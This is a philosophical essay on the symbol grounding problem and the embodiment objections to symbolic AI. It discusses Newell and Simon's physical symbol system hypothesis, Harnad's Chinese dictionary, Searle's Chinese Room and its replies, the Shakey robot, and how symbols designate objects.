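# Symbol grounding and embodiment as objections to symbolic AI

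## Symbolic AI and the physical symbol system hypothesis

Symbolic AI builds intelligent behaviour out of explicit symbol structures and rules that operate on them. A symbol is a physical pattern that a system stores, copies and combines by rule, and that can stand for something. For example, a computer can hold the characters BUS in memory as a pattern of electrical charges, and that pattern can stand for a bus. Researchers used this approach to write programs that proved theorems, played chess and planned the movements of robots. For roughly the first three decades of the field, many of them believed that thinking itself consists of manipulating symbols by rule.

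Critics raise two linked objections to the idea that symbols and rules are enough for intelligence. The symbol grounding problem is that a program's symbols have no meaning of their own unless something other than more symbols connects them to the world. The embodiment critique is that intelligence depends on a body that senses and acts. The two are linked because cameras, hands and wheels are the obvious means of connecting symbols to things. Both objections target a claim that two founders of the field, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, stated most clearly in their physical symbol system hypothesis.

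### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University had been writing AI programs since the mid-1950s when they gave the lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. The published version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976), defines a physical symbol system. Such a system holds symbols, which are physical patterns that occur as parts of expressions. An expression consists of several instances, or tokens, of symbols in some physical relation, such as one token being next to another. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions, so its stock of expressions changes as it runs.

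In Newell and Simon's terms, an expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates one of the system's own processes and the system can carry that process out, which is how a computer runs a stored program. They also require that a symbol can designate any expression, that each process the machine is capable of has an expression that designates it, that expressions last until a process changes or deletes them, and that the machine has essentially unlimited room for them. An ordinary computer running LISP, a programming language for manipulating lists of symbols, comes very close to meeting this definition, so Newell and Simon were making a claim about a familiar kind of machine.

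Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". By "necessary" they mean that any system with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they mean that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised further to show general intelligence, which is much weaker than saying that computers are already intelligent. "General intelligent action" has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, and within some limits of speed and complexity, the system's behaviour suits its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment. Because the hypothesis defines intelligence by behaviour, someone could accept the sufficiency claim and still doubt that the symbols mean anything to the machine.

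Newell and Simon insist that the physical symbol system hypothesis is empirical, that it "could indeed be false", and that only evidence about the natural world can count for or against it. They compare it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, short qualitative statements that told scientists what to look for. They also say that an intelligent system itself has the architecture of a symbol system, which is a stronger claim than the familiar point that a universal computer can carry out any computation someone can specify.

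Newell and Simon supported the sufficiency claim with twenty years of programs. Chess programs had gone from legal play to competing with serious amateurs in ten or fifteen years, and other programs handled puzzles, scheduling, natural language and visual scenes. For the necessity claim, they cited psychological research in which people thought aloud as they solved problems and researchers wrote symbolic programs that modelled what they did. They also pointed to the lack of a rival, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This evidence has some weight, but each program worked in a narrow domain, so the programs supported a claim about some intelligent action much better than one about general intelligent action. The argument from the lack of a rival would also fail if one appeared.

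### Rules that act on shape

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad worked from a stricter definition. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), assembled it from later work by Newell, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, and from the founders of the theory of computation. A symbol system, on this account, has eight properties:

1. It has a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape or events in a computer.
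2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens and strings of tokens.
4. The rules act purely on the shape of the tokens and never on their meaning.
5. What the rules do is combine and recombine tokens.
6. Some tokens are primitive, with no parts that are tokens.
7. Others are composite strings.
8. The entire system (tokens, strings, rules and every permitted manipulation) is open to a systematic interpretation, on which its parts stand for objects or describe states of affairs.

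"Shape" here means any physical difference that lets the machine tell one token from another, such as two different patterns of bits. Harnad uses a thermostat as an example of what the definition excludes. An observer can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees and turn it off above 70", but the device contains no tokens that spell out that rule. Harnad, drawing on Wittgenstein, says that it behaves in accordance with the rule without following it. A device also fails to meet the definition if only one part of it can be interpreted, because the interpretation has to cover the whole.

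Newell and Simon's definition includes a relation to objects, while Harnad's requires only that the system can be interpreted consistently. This difference matters for grounding because a system can have all eight of Harnad's properties even if only someone's interpretation connects it to the world.

A program with three facts and two rules illustrates this. The right-hand column shows the same program with every name replaced by an arbitrary string.

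| | Readable names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | WET(ROAD) | G1(G6) |
| Fact | FREEZING(ROAD) | G2(G6) |
| Fact | ON(BUS, ROAD) | G3(G7, G6) |
| Rule | if WET(x) and FREEZING(x), add ICY(x) | if G1(x) and G2(x), add G4(x) |
| Rule | if ICY(x) and ON(y, x), add LATE(y) | if G4(x) and G3(y, x), add G5(y) |

In the readable version, the machine looks for a token to put in place of x so that both conditions of the upper rule match stored facts. ROAD works, so the machine stores ICY(ROAD). The lower rule now matches, with ROAD for x and BUS for y, so the machine stores LATE(BUS). It then finds no new matches and stops. To a reader, the program has worked out that the bus will be late because the road is icy.

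In the renamed version, the machine substitutes G6 for x and stores G4(G6), then substitutes G7 for y, stores G5(G7) and stops. It makes the same comparisons in the same order and ends with the same number of facts. WET matches WET because the two patterns are alike, and G1 matches G1 for the same reason. So the machine doesn't use the meanings of "wet" or "bus", even in the version with readable names. The renaming kept "if", "and" and "add" only because the program that applies the rules reacts to them, and a programmer could replace those too by changing the program to match.

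The renamed version can also be read in ways that have nothing to do with buses. G1 could mean "dry", G2 "hot", G3 "inside", G4 "a fire risk" and G5 "closed", with G6 naming a forest and G7 a campsite. Every line still makes sense, and the conclusion is that the campsite is closed. Property 8 guarantees that some systematic reading fits but does not determine which one.

AI researchers knew that readable names could make a program seem to understand more than it did. In 1976 one of them, Drew McDermott, recommended replacing such names with arbitrary ones as a discipline. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, reproduces his example of a program that represents happiness as a state of mind. If STATE-OF-MIND is changed to G1073, McDermott wrote, the statement "looks much more dubious". He also complained about researchers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, in a passage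 that the web note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone of what it does. His advice was for people building symbolic programs, and it leaves open whether a better program could justify such names.

### Shakey, a symbolic program with a camera

The bus program has no sensors, and a defender of symbolic AI may fairly reply that nobody expected it to know about roads. Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, is a better test because it did have sensors. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main technical reports. The robot carried a television camera, a range-finder and "cat-whisker" touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a computer elsewhere in the building. The team called its surroundings "real, but contrived".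 They were a few rooms containing large blocks. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that the team painted the blocks so that the edges would show up on the low-resolution camera.

The software relied on a central world model, a store of statements in predicate calculus, the standard notation of formal logic. For example, INROOM(BOX1,RCLK) places a certain box in the room with the clock. For one set of experiments, the model began with 170 such statements. The system labelled doors, walls and rooms with strings such as d1, f203 and r4450, and a separate NAME statement let a person type "halldoor" instead.

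Special-purpose routines updated the model from camera pictures. To locate a box whose position was known only roughly, the program pointed the camera at the expected spot, took a picture and erased everything above the calculated line where the wall met the floor. It divided the rest into regions, scored each for size, outline, brightness and height in the picture, and took the best-scoring region as the floor. It used a similar score to pick out the neighbouring regions most likely to be faces of the box. The program then found the corners where those faces met the floor, converted them into floor coordinates and wrote the result into the model.

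A program called STRIPS did the planning. It described each action by the statements that must be true beforehand, those the action makes false and those it makes true. Suppose the robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, door D1 joins the rooms, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS cannot prove the goal from the model, so it looks for an action that would supply the missing statement and finds PUSHTHRU, which pushes an object through a door. That action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so getting the robot there becomes a new goal. GOTHRU, which moves the robot through a door, would achieve it, and its conditions already hold. The plan is to go through D1 into R2 and push the box back through D1.

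Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. After each action, it found the step closest to the goal whose conditions now held in the model and executed that step. If a push had failed, it would repeat an earlier step, and if some steps had become unnecessary by chance, it would skip them. Kuipers and colleagues stress the importance of this, since a planner that only prints its plan does not have to handle physical failures such as a box slipping.

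Shakey's symbols are connected to the world in a way that G6 and G7 are not. If someone moves the box, the model contains different coordinates after the next picture. But the team made much of this connection in advance by choosing the model's predicates, writing the scoring formulas, and keeping the rooms so bare that a region beside the floor was nearly always a wall or a block. The program that checked whether a path was clear gave false alarms at steep camera angles because of the texture of the floor tiles. Nilsson's reports describe this as a major shortcoming of special-purpose vision routines, whose simple criteria could not cope with varied circumstances.

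### Neural networks

Newell and Simon could find no rival to their hypothesis in 1976, but neural networks now provide one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network as a set of simple units joined by links, each with a numerical weight. How active a unit becomes depends on the sum of the activity reaching it, with each contribution multiplied by the weight of its link. A learning algorithm shows the network examples and gradually adjusts the weights until inputs lead to suitable outputs, without anyone writing rules into the network. The activity of a group of units at any moment is a list of numbers, or vector, and the network represents words, images and its own intermediate results as vectors. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with SOAR, a well-known symbolic model of the mind,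 which explicitly stores and manipulates symbols in its memory. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that these networks weaken the case for the "necessary" half of the hypothesis. Theorists used to infer that minds must be symbolic because people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from few examples. Networks now do much the same. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. These abilities therefore no longer show that minds must be symbolic, though minds could still be. But Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems, such as human languages.

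Unlike the bus program, language models are also affected by renaming. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested this by disguising the names in a set of planning problems. Classical planning programs, which descend from STRIPS, scored exactly as before. The language model GPT-4.1 went from solving 20 problems to solving none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, held up much better, though it generated far more intermediate reasoning. In the four types of problem that it failed to recognise behind the new names, it solved four fewer problems in one type and one fewer in each of the others. Names therefore affect what a language model does, presumably because its training text contained them many times, but this does not establish that they have meaning for the model.

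### Derived and intrinsic meaning

That last question requires a distinction that Dennett and Haugeland (1987) set out in *Intentionality*. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon only because people who have beliefs about him use them as a sentence, so their meaning is derived. A belief about Napoleon seems to be different, since nobody has to read it and assign it a topic. Philosophers who accept this appearance say that the belief has original or intrinsic meaning, which is meaning for the believer regardless of who else interprets it. If an encyclopedia is put into a computer that answers typed questions, the machine is still a tool on the usual view, even if a naive user might mistake it for a person, and its answers are about things in the same way the printed volumes were.

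Adding sensors does not obviously give a machine's states meaning of their own. Dennett and Haugeland describe a drinks machine with a device that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the device enters a state that might be read as "genuine quarter here". If the machine is moved to Panama, where a local coin struck from the same metal stock triggers the same state, the state counts as detecting the Panamanian coin and the American quarter becomes the fake, though nothing inside the device has changed. What the state is about, and what counts as a mistake, depends on the people using the machine.

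Harnad demands that a symbol system's interpretation be intrinsic to it, not parasitic on the meanings in our heads. The bus program clearly fails to meet this demand, as the campsite reading shows. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language, extends the objection to every program that manipulates symbols by their shape alone. But the demand presupposes that human thoughts have intrinsic meaning. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to deny this and treat mental states as representations whose meaning is no more original than that of a sentence or a map. If that is correct, a machine whose symbols have only derived meaning lacks no kind of meaning that people have.

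## The argument that symbols in a computer have no meaning of their own

The bus program has three facts and two rules, so few people would expect its strings to mean anything to it. A defender of symbolic AI could reply that the program is just too small, and that one able to hold a whole conversation would understand what it was talking about. Searle's Chinese Room and Harnad's Chinese dictionary are the two best-known thought experiments against that view. Searle supposes that the program converses perfectly and argues that it still understands nothing. Harnad asks how anyone could learn what symbols mean from other symbols alone.

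### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to claims about real software. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories by using stored background information about, for example, restaurants. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it would say no, although the story leaves this out, and Schank's programs could give similar answers. Some supporters held that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, calls this position "strong AI". He has no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

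Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to the first batch by shape. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. To the people outside, his answers look equally good in both languages, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. For the Chinese stories he has done everything a computer running the program would do, so he concludes that the computer does not understand them either.

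The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets this out with two premises. Splitting them further makes it easier to see where the critics disagree:

1. If strong AI is true, there is some program that produces an understanding of Chinese simply by running.
2. Searle could run that program by hand.
3. He would not understand Chinese as a result.
4. If he would not understand it, nothing else would come to understand it through his running the program.
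5. So no program produces an understanding of Chinese simply by running, and strong AI is false.

A few critics deny premise 2, that Searle could run the program. In 1991 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that in a real implementation each symbol must directly cause the next step, with no person in between, so a man looking up rules is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms. Larry Hauser doubts premise 3, because Searle might understand Chinese even if it seems to him that he doesn't. Paul and Patricia Churchland agree that the room does not understand Chinese, but they distrust the intuition behind the argument. Their analogy is someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light is not an electromagnetic wave.

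Searle later generalised the argument. Programs are purely formal, in that they process symbols only by their shapes (syntax), while minds have contents, in that thoughts are about things (semantics). Syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so programs by themselves are not sufficient for minds. Searle offers the room as support for the claim about syntax and semantics, but in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he also calls that claim a "simple logical truth". Unless it is one, in which case the room only illustrates it, the argument depends heavily on a single imagined case.

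### The systems reply

The most common objection is to premise 4, which infers from Searle's ignorance of Chinese that there is no understanding at all. Objectors say that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would still not understand Chinese, and neither would the system, "because the system is just a part of him".

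That last inference is weak, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Jack Copeland: modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch a cricket ball. Most people who catch one could not solve a tensor equation themselves. The computer scientist John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) makes a similar point with Stevenson's story of Jekyll and Hyde. Mr Hyde is the man who carries out the program in his head, and Dr Jekyll is the process he carries out. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided that Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding.

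David Cole asks what would happen if the people outside the room asked personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast, or draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the questions, it is not Searle, so his sincere report that he understands nothing doesn't settle whether anyone does.

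Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that they are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man knows about the rules, and Searle's critics attribute understanding of Chinese to the subsystem, not to the man. Searle's better reply is that the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that its inputs and outputs match a native speaker's. The dispute is over whether such a match is good enough evidence of understanding. He adds that if a program between input and output were enough, his stomach would understand things too, since it processes information at some level of description. A critic can reply that stomachs do not hold conversations, but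 this helps only someone who already accepts conversation as evidence of understanding.

Daniel Dennett thinks Searle is asking about the wrong agent. Dennett had said that he understands English and his brain does not, and Searle compared this to a man insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied in The New York Review of Books that the comparison depends on the choice of verb. Nobody says that a stomach eats pizza, and it makes little sense to ask which part of a person enjoys it. If "understand" behaves like "enjoy", it applies to whole agents, and the man following the rules need not be the relevant agent.

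The critics have a good case that Searle's ignorance does not rule out understanding elsewhere, but they have not shown that any exists. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) calls the systems reply "uncritical hand-waving". If the man does not understand, Harnad sees no reason why adding chalk, a blackboard and the walls of the room should produce something that does.

### The Chinese dictionary

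Harnad's own example has a difficult version and, he thinks, an impossible one. In the difficult version, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. They look up the word for zebra and find the characters for "horse" and "stripes". They don't know these either, so they look them up and find more characters. They can continue like this forever without learning what any of the words mean.

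Codebreakers have made sense of ancient languages and secret messages that nobody translated for them, but they are not a counterexample because they already had a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. Harnad notes that they also use word frequencies and expectations about what an ancient culture or an enemy government would probably write about. Someone who guesses that a message concerns troop movements is using knowledge that did not come from the message. The same resources would help the person with the dictionary, which is why this version is difficult but not impossible.

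In the impossible version, the person has to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a first language. They have no other language to translate into and have never seen a horse. Harnad thinks that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in much the same position. More text would not help, he says, even if the learner had the whole of Chinese literature and every Chinese computer program. His argument can be set out in the same way as Searle's:

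1. A purely symbolic system has only symbols and rules that act on their shapes.
2. So anything that the system could use to explain one symbol consists of more symbols.
3. Symbols that mean nothing to the system cannot give one another meaning.
4. Our thoughts mean something to us, whether or not anybody else interprets them.
5. So thinking is not just symbol manipulation, and some of our symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.

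This leads to what Harnad calls the symbol grounding problem, which is how the meanings of a system's symbols can belong to the system itself, rather than to the people who interpret it, and what those meanings could rest on besides more meaningless symbols. He proposes connecting elementary words to categories that the system learns through its senses.

Dennett denies premise 4 because he thinks all meaning is derived, including the meaning of our thoughts. Fodor rejects the picture in premise 1 because he thinks a symbolic mind also has connections to the world. Supporters of conceptual role theories deny premise 3 because they think a state gets its meaning from its connections with other states of the same system. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a computer's state might represent a kiwi because of its links to "bird" and "flightless". The person with the dictionary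 is a poor test of this theory, since they read the network of definitions from outside and do not think with it. The theory still has to explain how a network of links comes to be about birds rather than something else with the same pattern. Language models have made this dispute more pressing because they learn to write fluent Chinese largely from text, but their fluency does not show that their words are about anything.

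### The robot reply and connection "in the right way"

Supporters of the robot reply accept that Schank's program does not understand stories. They propose putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can do something like seeing and acting. Searle replies that they thereby concede his main point, because they make understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he knows neither fact and still matches characters only by their shapes.

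If Searle worked through Shakey's program by hand, he would receive strings of numbers, follow the scoring rules and store a new position for BOX1 without knowing that there was a box. But the stored position would still change when somebody moved the box. Fodor, Fred Dretske and others have developed theories on which a state gets its content from its causal connections to the things it represents. On these theories, a system's states can have meaning even if the system does not know that they do. If one of these theories is right, Searle's ignorance does not show that the robot's states lack meaning.

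Harnad has a different objection, that Searle can do by hand only the robot's computing, not its sensing. A computer could take over a thermostat's decision to turn on the furnace, but it could not replace the thermometer or the furnace. Similarly, a camera turns light into signals, which cannot be done by matching characters. The man inside the robot is therefore doing only part of what the robot does. He cannot escape this by memorising the whole system, as he did with the rulebook, because he cannot memorise a camera. Harnad answers the objection that the camera merely supplies more code by saying that light produces only code at the retina too.

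Harnad also suggests that wiring a computer to particular sensors and motors fixes some of the interpretations of its states. Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine gives reason for caution, since moving it to Panama changed what its coin detector detected without changing its wiring.

Fodor gave his best-known answer in 1980, in a commentary published with Searle's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he granted that running the same program as a brain is not sufficient for having beliefs, but argued that a computer might have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. A man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection, but that does not show that every other kind is wrong. The logic is good, but Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were.

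Symbolists usually say that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad replies that finding the right way is "virtually coextensive with the problem of cognition itself". If every definition in the Chinese dictionary had the right connection to the world, he remarks, we would hardly need the words they define. He objects in particular to the idea that thinking happens in a self-contained symbolic module that engineers could make see just by plugging it into cameras and motors.

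Shakey illustrates Harnad's point. Its planner, STRIPS, could plan with the symbol BOX1 because the team had already written vision routines that connected BOX1 to a box, and those routines could not cope with varied surroundings. This does not refute Fodor, because if engineers solved that problem, the result could still be a symbol system whose symbols are about things. Harnad's complaint is that the symbolists had left most of the work of connecting symbols to things undone and regarded it as a detail.

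### Interpretation, grounding and meaning

Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, argues that symbols would be ungrounded "even if only one, unique interpretation of a symbol system were possible". He says Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater were mistaken to think that the trouble with ungrounded symbols is that they have too many interpretations. The campsite reading makes it easy to see that the bus program's symbols depend on a person to interpret them. They would still depend on one if a programmer kept adding facts until only the reading about buses and roads fitted.

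Harnad also distinguishes grounding from meaning. A symbol is grounded only if its connection to its object does not depend entirely on an outside interpreter. He calls his standard for a fully grounded system the Total Turing Test. The ordinary Turing Test covers only written conversation, while the total version also requires a robot to be indistinguishable from a person in how it deals with objects. When such a robot produces the sentence "the cat is on the mat", it also behaves towards the cat and the mat in ways that fit the sentence. It would still use the word CAT to pick out cats, whatever anyone else took the word to mean.

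Even then, Harnad says, the robot's symbols might mean nothing to it. He knows of no way to prove that grounding is sufficient for meaning, and no way to prove that it is necessary, since an ungrounded system could conceivably have meanings of its own. He thinks a robot with full human capacities would have a mind, but he calls this a bet, though one he has reasons for. This fits a distinction in his 1989 paper between the problem of how symbols can stand for things at all and the problem of how anyone comes to experience them as meaningful, as English speakers experience English. Grounding is an attempt to solve the first problem.

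Harnad and Searle appear to mean different things by "intrinsic" meaning. In 1990 Harnad wrote that a system which passed his tests would have meanings "intrinsic to the dedicated symbol system itself", but he warned that this would not guarantee subjective meaning. Searle appears to require more, because he thinks that a state with intrinsic meaning must at least be capable of being conscious. A robot could therefore meet Harnad's 1990 standard but not Searle's.

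Harnad's caution also weakens the dictionary argument. If nobody can prove that grounding is necessary for meaning, then nobody can prove premise 3, that symbols which mean nothing to a system cannot give one another meaning. The picture of the lost learner makes this a plausible assumption. Harnad's infinite regress supports a narrower conclusion. If every symbol got its meaning from an interpreter, and the interpreter's thoughts were symbols that needed an interpreter too, the explanation would never end. So interpretation by others cannot be the source of all meaning, but the regress does not show what the source is.

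### Whether symbol systems lack meaning

If "syntax is insufficient for semantics" means only that rules about shapes do not specify what the shapes stand for, it is hard to deny, and the campsite reading establishes it. But a machine running a program is more than a list of rules. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody argument, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Georges Rey adds that symbols a program picks out by shape can still have meanings, even though the program's rules do not use those meanings.

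Searle accepts part of this. He says that people can think and are instances of any number of programs, but that they think because of the causal powers of their brains, not because of those programs. He treats it as an empirical question whether other materials could have the same powers. So on his view a system can follow formal rules and also have meaningful states. The cake parody has a weakness, though, because everyone knows what the oven adds to the recipe, while a defender of a program with no sensors has to say what running it adds. Searle points out that a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes could run the same program.

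Herbert Simon, who helped formulate the physical symbol system hypothesis, answered Searle in 2002 with Stuart Eisenstadt. They accepted that Searle had refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing Test must understand, but denied that he had ruled out programming a computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. They cited, among other evidence, programs that learn to associate words with things detected through sensors. Their distinction seems right, because the Chinese Room gives good reason to think that following rules does not by itself explain meaning, but does not show that symbol systems have none.

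The physical symbol system hypothesis also survives because Newell and Simon defined general intelligence by behaviour, and Searle supposes from the start that the room's behaviour is perfect. Harnad agrees that, strictly speaking, grounding is a problem for models of the mind and not for AI in general. If symbols alone produced all the performance that engineers wanted, he would see no reason to insist that they have intrinsic meaning. But he suspected that the lack of grounding would show in performance. His example was a program that describes a scene fluently but fails to infer that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers could add a rule for that case, but he thought that such cases would never run out. This was a fair criticism of the programs of the 1980s, but it is weaker now that language models easily answer such questions without anyone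 writing rules for them.

Searle's real target is a bolder claim, which he attributes to Newell, that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon's definition of such a system also includes designation, a relation between expressions and objects. Whether a man matching shapes in a room is operating such a system therefore depends on how much designation requires.

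## Whether a physical symbol system is already connected to the world

Some defenders of symbolic AI think that Searle and Harnad overlook part of the definition they are attacking. Newell and Simon require a physical symbol system to be able to designate objects as well as match shapes. If designation already connects symbols to things, a physical symbol system is grounded by definition, and the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to it. Whether this defence works depends on what a system must do to designate an object.

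### Designation and interpretation

Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 that an expression designates an object by giving a system access to that object. The system has access if it can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. They also wrote that the system "exists in a world of objects wider than" its own expressions, so an expression can designate something outside the machine.

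Newell and Simon modelled designation on computer memory. In their history, logicians such as Frege and Russell made progress by treating logic as a game with meaningless tokens, and Turing's theoretical machine then made the game mechanical without giving the tokens anything to stand for. Designation arrived in 1956 with list processing, a way of organising memory in which lists contain the addresses of other lists. Suppose the bus program keeps its facts about the road in a list at address 812. A rule about the road contains the number 812, so the machine goes to that location and uses whatever it finds there. If an earlier step has added ICY to the list, the machine behaves differently, although the number in the rule is the same. The address therefore designates the list. Newell and Simon could say that Harnad's definition, in which rules act on shape alone, describes the field before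 1956. Harnad could answer that the machine also follows an address by its shape.

Newell (1980), in *Physical symbol systems*, gave a more general version, which Augusto (2021) quotes in *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*. In this version, a symbol X designates Y only relative to a process P, and it does so if what P does when given X depends on Y. The process matters because the same pattern can work differently in different processes. For the process that fetches lists, 812 designates the list about the road, while a process that adds numbers treats it as a quantity.

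Newell also explains how a machine can designate a distant object. If an expression's form depends on an object when the expression enters memory, the behaviour of a process that uses the expression later also depends on that object, even if the object is now far away. The machine can directly access only its own memory, but it can designate anything that has affected the records stored there.

Newell and Simon use "interpretation" in a different sense from Harnad. For Harnad, an outsider interprets a symbol system by assigning meanings to its parts. For Newell and Simon, the system itself interprets an expression by carrying out the process that the expression designates. Shakey interprets PUSHTHRU by running its pushing routine. Augusto points out that this requires no homunculus, a little person inside the machine who reads the expression and decides what to do, because the expression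 itself sets off the process. This is the best case for built-in meaning, since the link between PUSHTHRU and the routine does not depend on how anyone reads the name. But the routine moves a box only because the robot has wheels and motors. In a computer without them, the same expression would set off only calculations.

### The argument that grounding is built in

In 2007 Nils Nilsson, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, answered the critics by arguing that they overlook designation, which assumes grounding through perception and action "whenever necessary". He did not think grounding was always necessary, because expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to facts typed in by a user, do useful work without it.

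Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, describe how perception and action could connect a symbol system to the world. They were replying to researchers who thought that people and robots mostly act by responding directly to their surroundings, without internal symbols. On Vera and Simon's account, certain patterns of sensory stimulation cause a system to create a symbol in its memory, CAT, that designates the animal. The word "cat" has a separate symbol, and each can call up the other by association. Creating CAT also gives the system access to what it has stored about cats, much as an index entry leads to pages in an encyclopedia. Another symbol may designate the act of petting, with settings that aim the movement at the cat. Perceptual and motor processes therefore connect the system to its environment, "providing it with its semantics, the operational definitions of its symbols".

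Vera and Simon say that the connection between a concept such as "China" and what it denotes can be complex and very indirect, and they do not claim that every symbol works like CAT. For a full theory of denotation, they refer readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke.

Harnad could accept much of this, since he also wants symbols such as CAT to be connected to cats through the senses. But he denies that a system has this connection just by being a physical symbol system. Vera and Simon make it seem so because their description of such a system includes processes that form symbols from sensory stimuli and processes that turn symbols into movement. The 1976 definition mentions only processes that turn expressions into other expressions, so a computer with no sensors could meet it. The defence is therefore much stronger for robots than for the theorem provers and puzzle solvers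 that supplied much of the early evidence for the hypothesis.

### Four systems and what their symbols designate

A doctor using an expert system for infections types "yes" when prompted about whether the patient has a fever, and the program applies its rules and recommends a drug. The program's symbols designate structures in its own memory. They also designate the patient's fever in Newell's sense, because the recommendation depends on the stored "yes", which depends on the patient. Newell does not require the machine to make the record itself. A different patient could have led to different advice, but this dependence runs through a doctor who understood the question. If a programmer replaced the names in the program with arbitrary strings and a forester typed in answers about a forest, the program's advice would depend on the forest.

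Designation does choose between readings like the bus and the campsite, but here it relies on a person's understanding, which grounding is supposed to do without. This reliance also explains why Nilsson is right that such programs are useful. The doctor connects the program to the world by examining the patient and then giving the drug. Schank's story programs are similar, because their information about restaurants depends on people who have eaten in them. By this weak standard, the characters in Searle's room designate hamburgers, and the man may well be operating a physical symbol system.

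A chess program needs much less from outside. Newell and Simon say that stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. A chess program can test for checkmate and generate moves, and the positions it works on are symbol structures. Whether something is a white queen depends only on its role in the game, so players can replace a lost queen with a coin, and the program's token serves as well as a wooden piece. A camera and an arm would let the program play on a wooden board, but they would not make its moves any more about chess. For the same reason, success at chess, puzzles and theorem proving is poor evidence that a system can designate things outside itself.

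In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms up and works the furnace switch. On Newell's definition, the bend designates the temperature relative to the switch, because what the switch does depends on how warm the room is. The furnace in turn affects the temperature, and all this happens even when nobody is there to interpret it. But although the thermostat is connected to the world, it is not a physical symbol system, because it has no expressions and no processes that create, copy or change them, and so it has no symbols to ground.

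Shakey's symbol BOX1 meets both halves of the 1976 definition, because the camera routines make the robot's plans depend on where the box is and the pushing routine moves the box. This works without anyone interpreting BOX1. If someone moves the box between the picture and the push, the robot acts on where the box used to be, as Newell's account of stored records would predict. Symbols within one robot can also differ in how they are connected to the world. If the team entered the position of a door by hand, the symbol d1 began much like the doctor's "yes", and it gained its own connection when the robot used it to drive through the door.

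### Symbols that designate only other symbols

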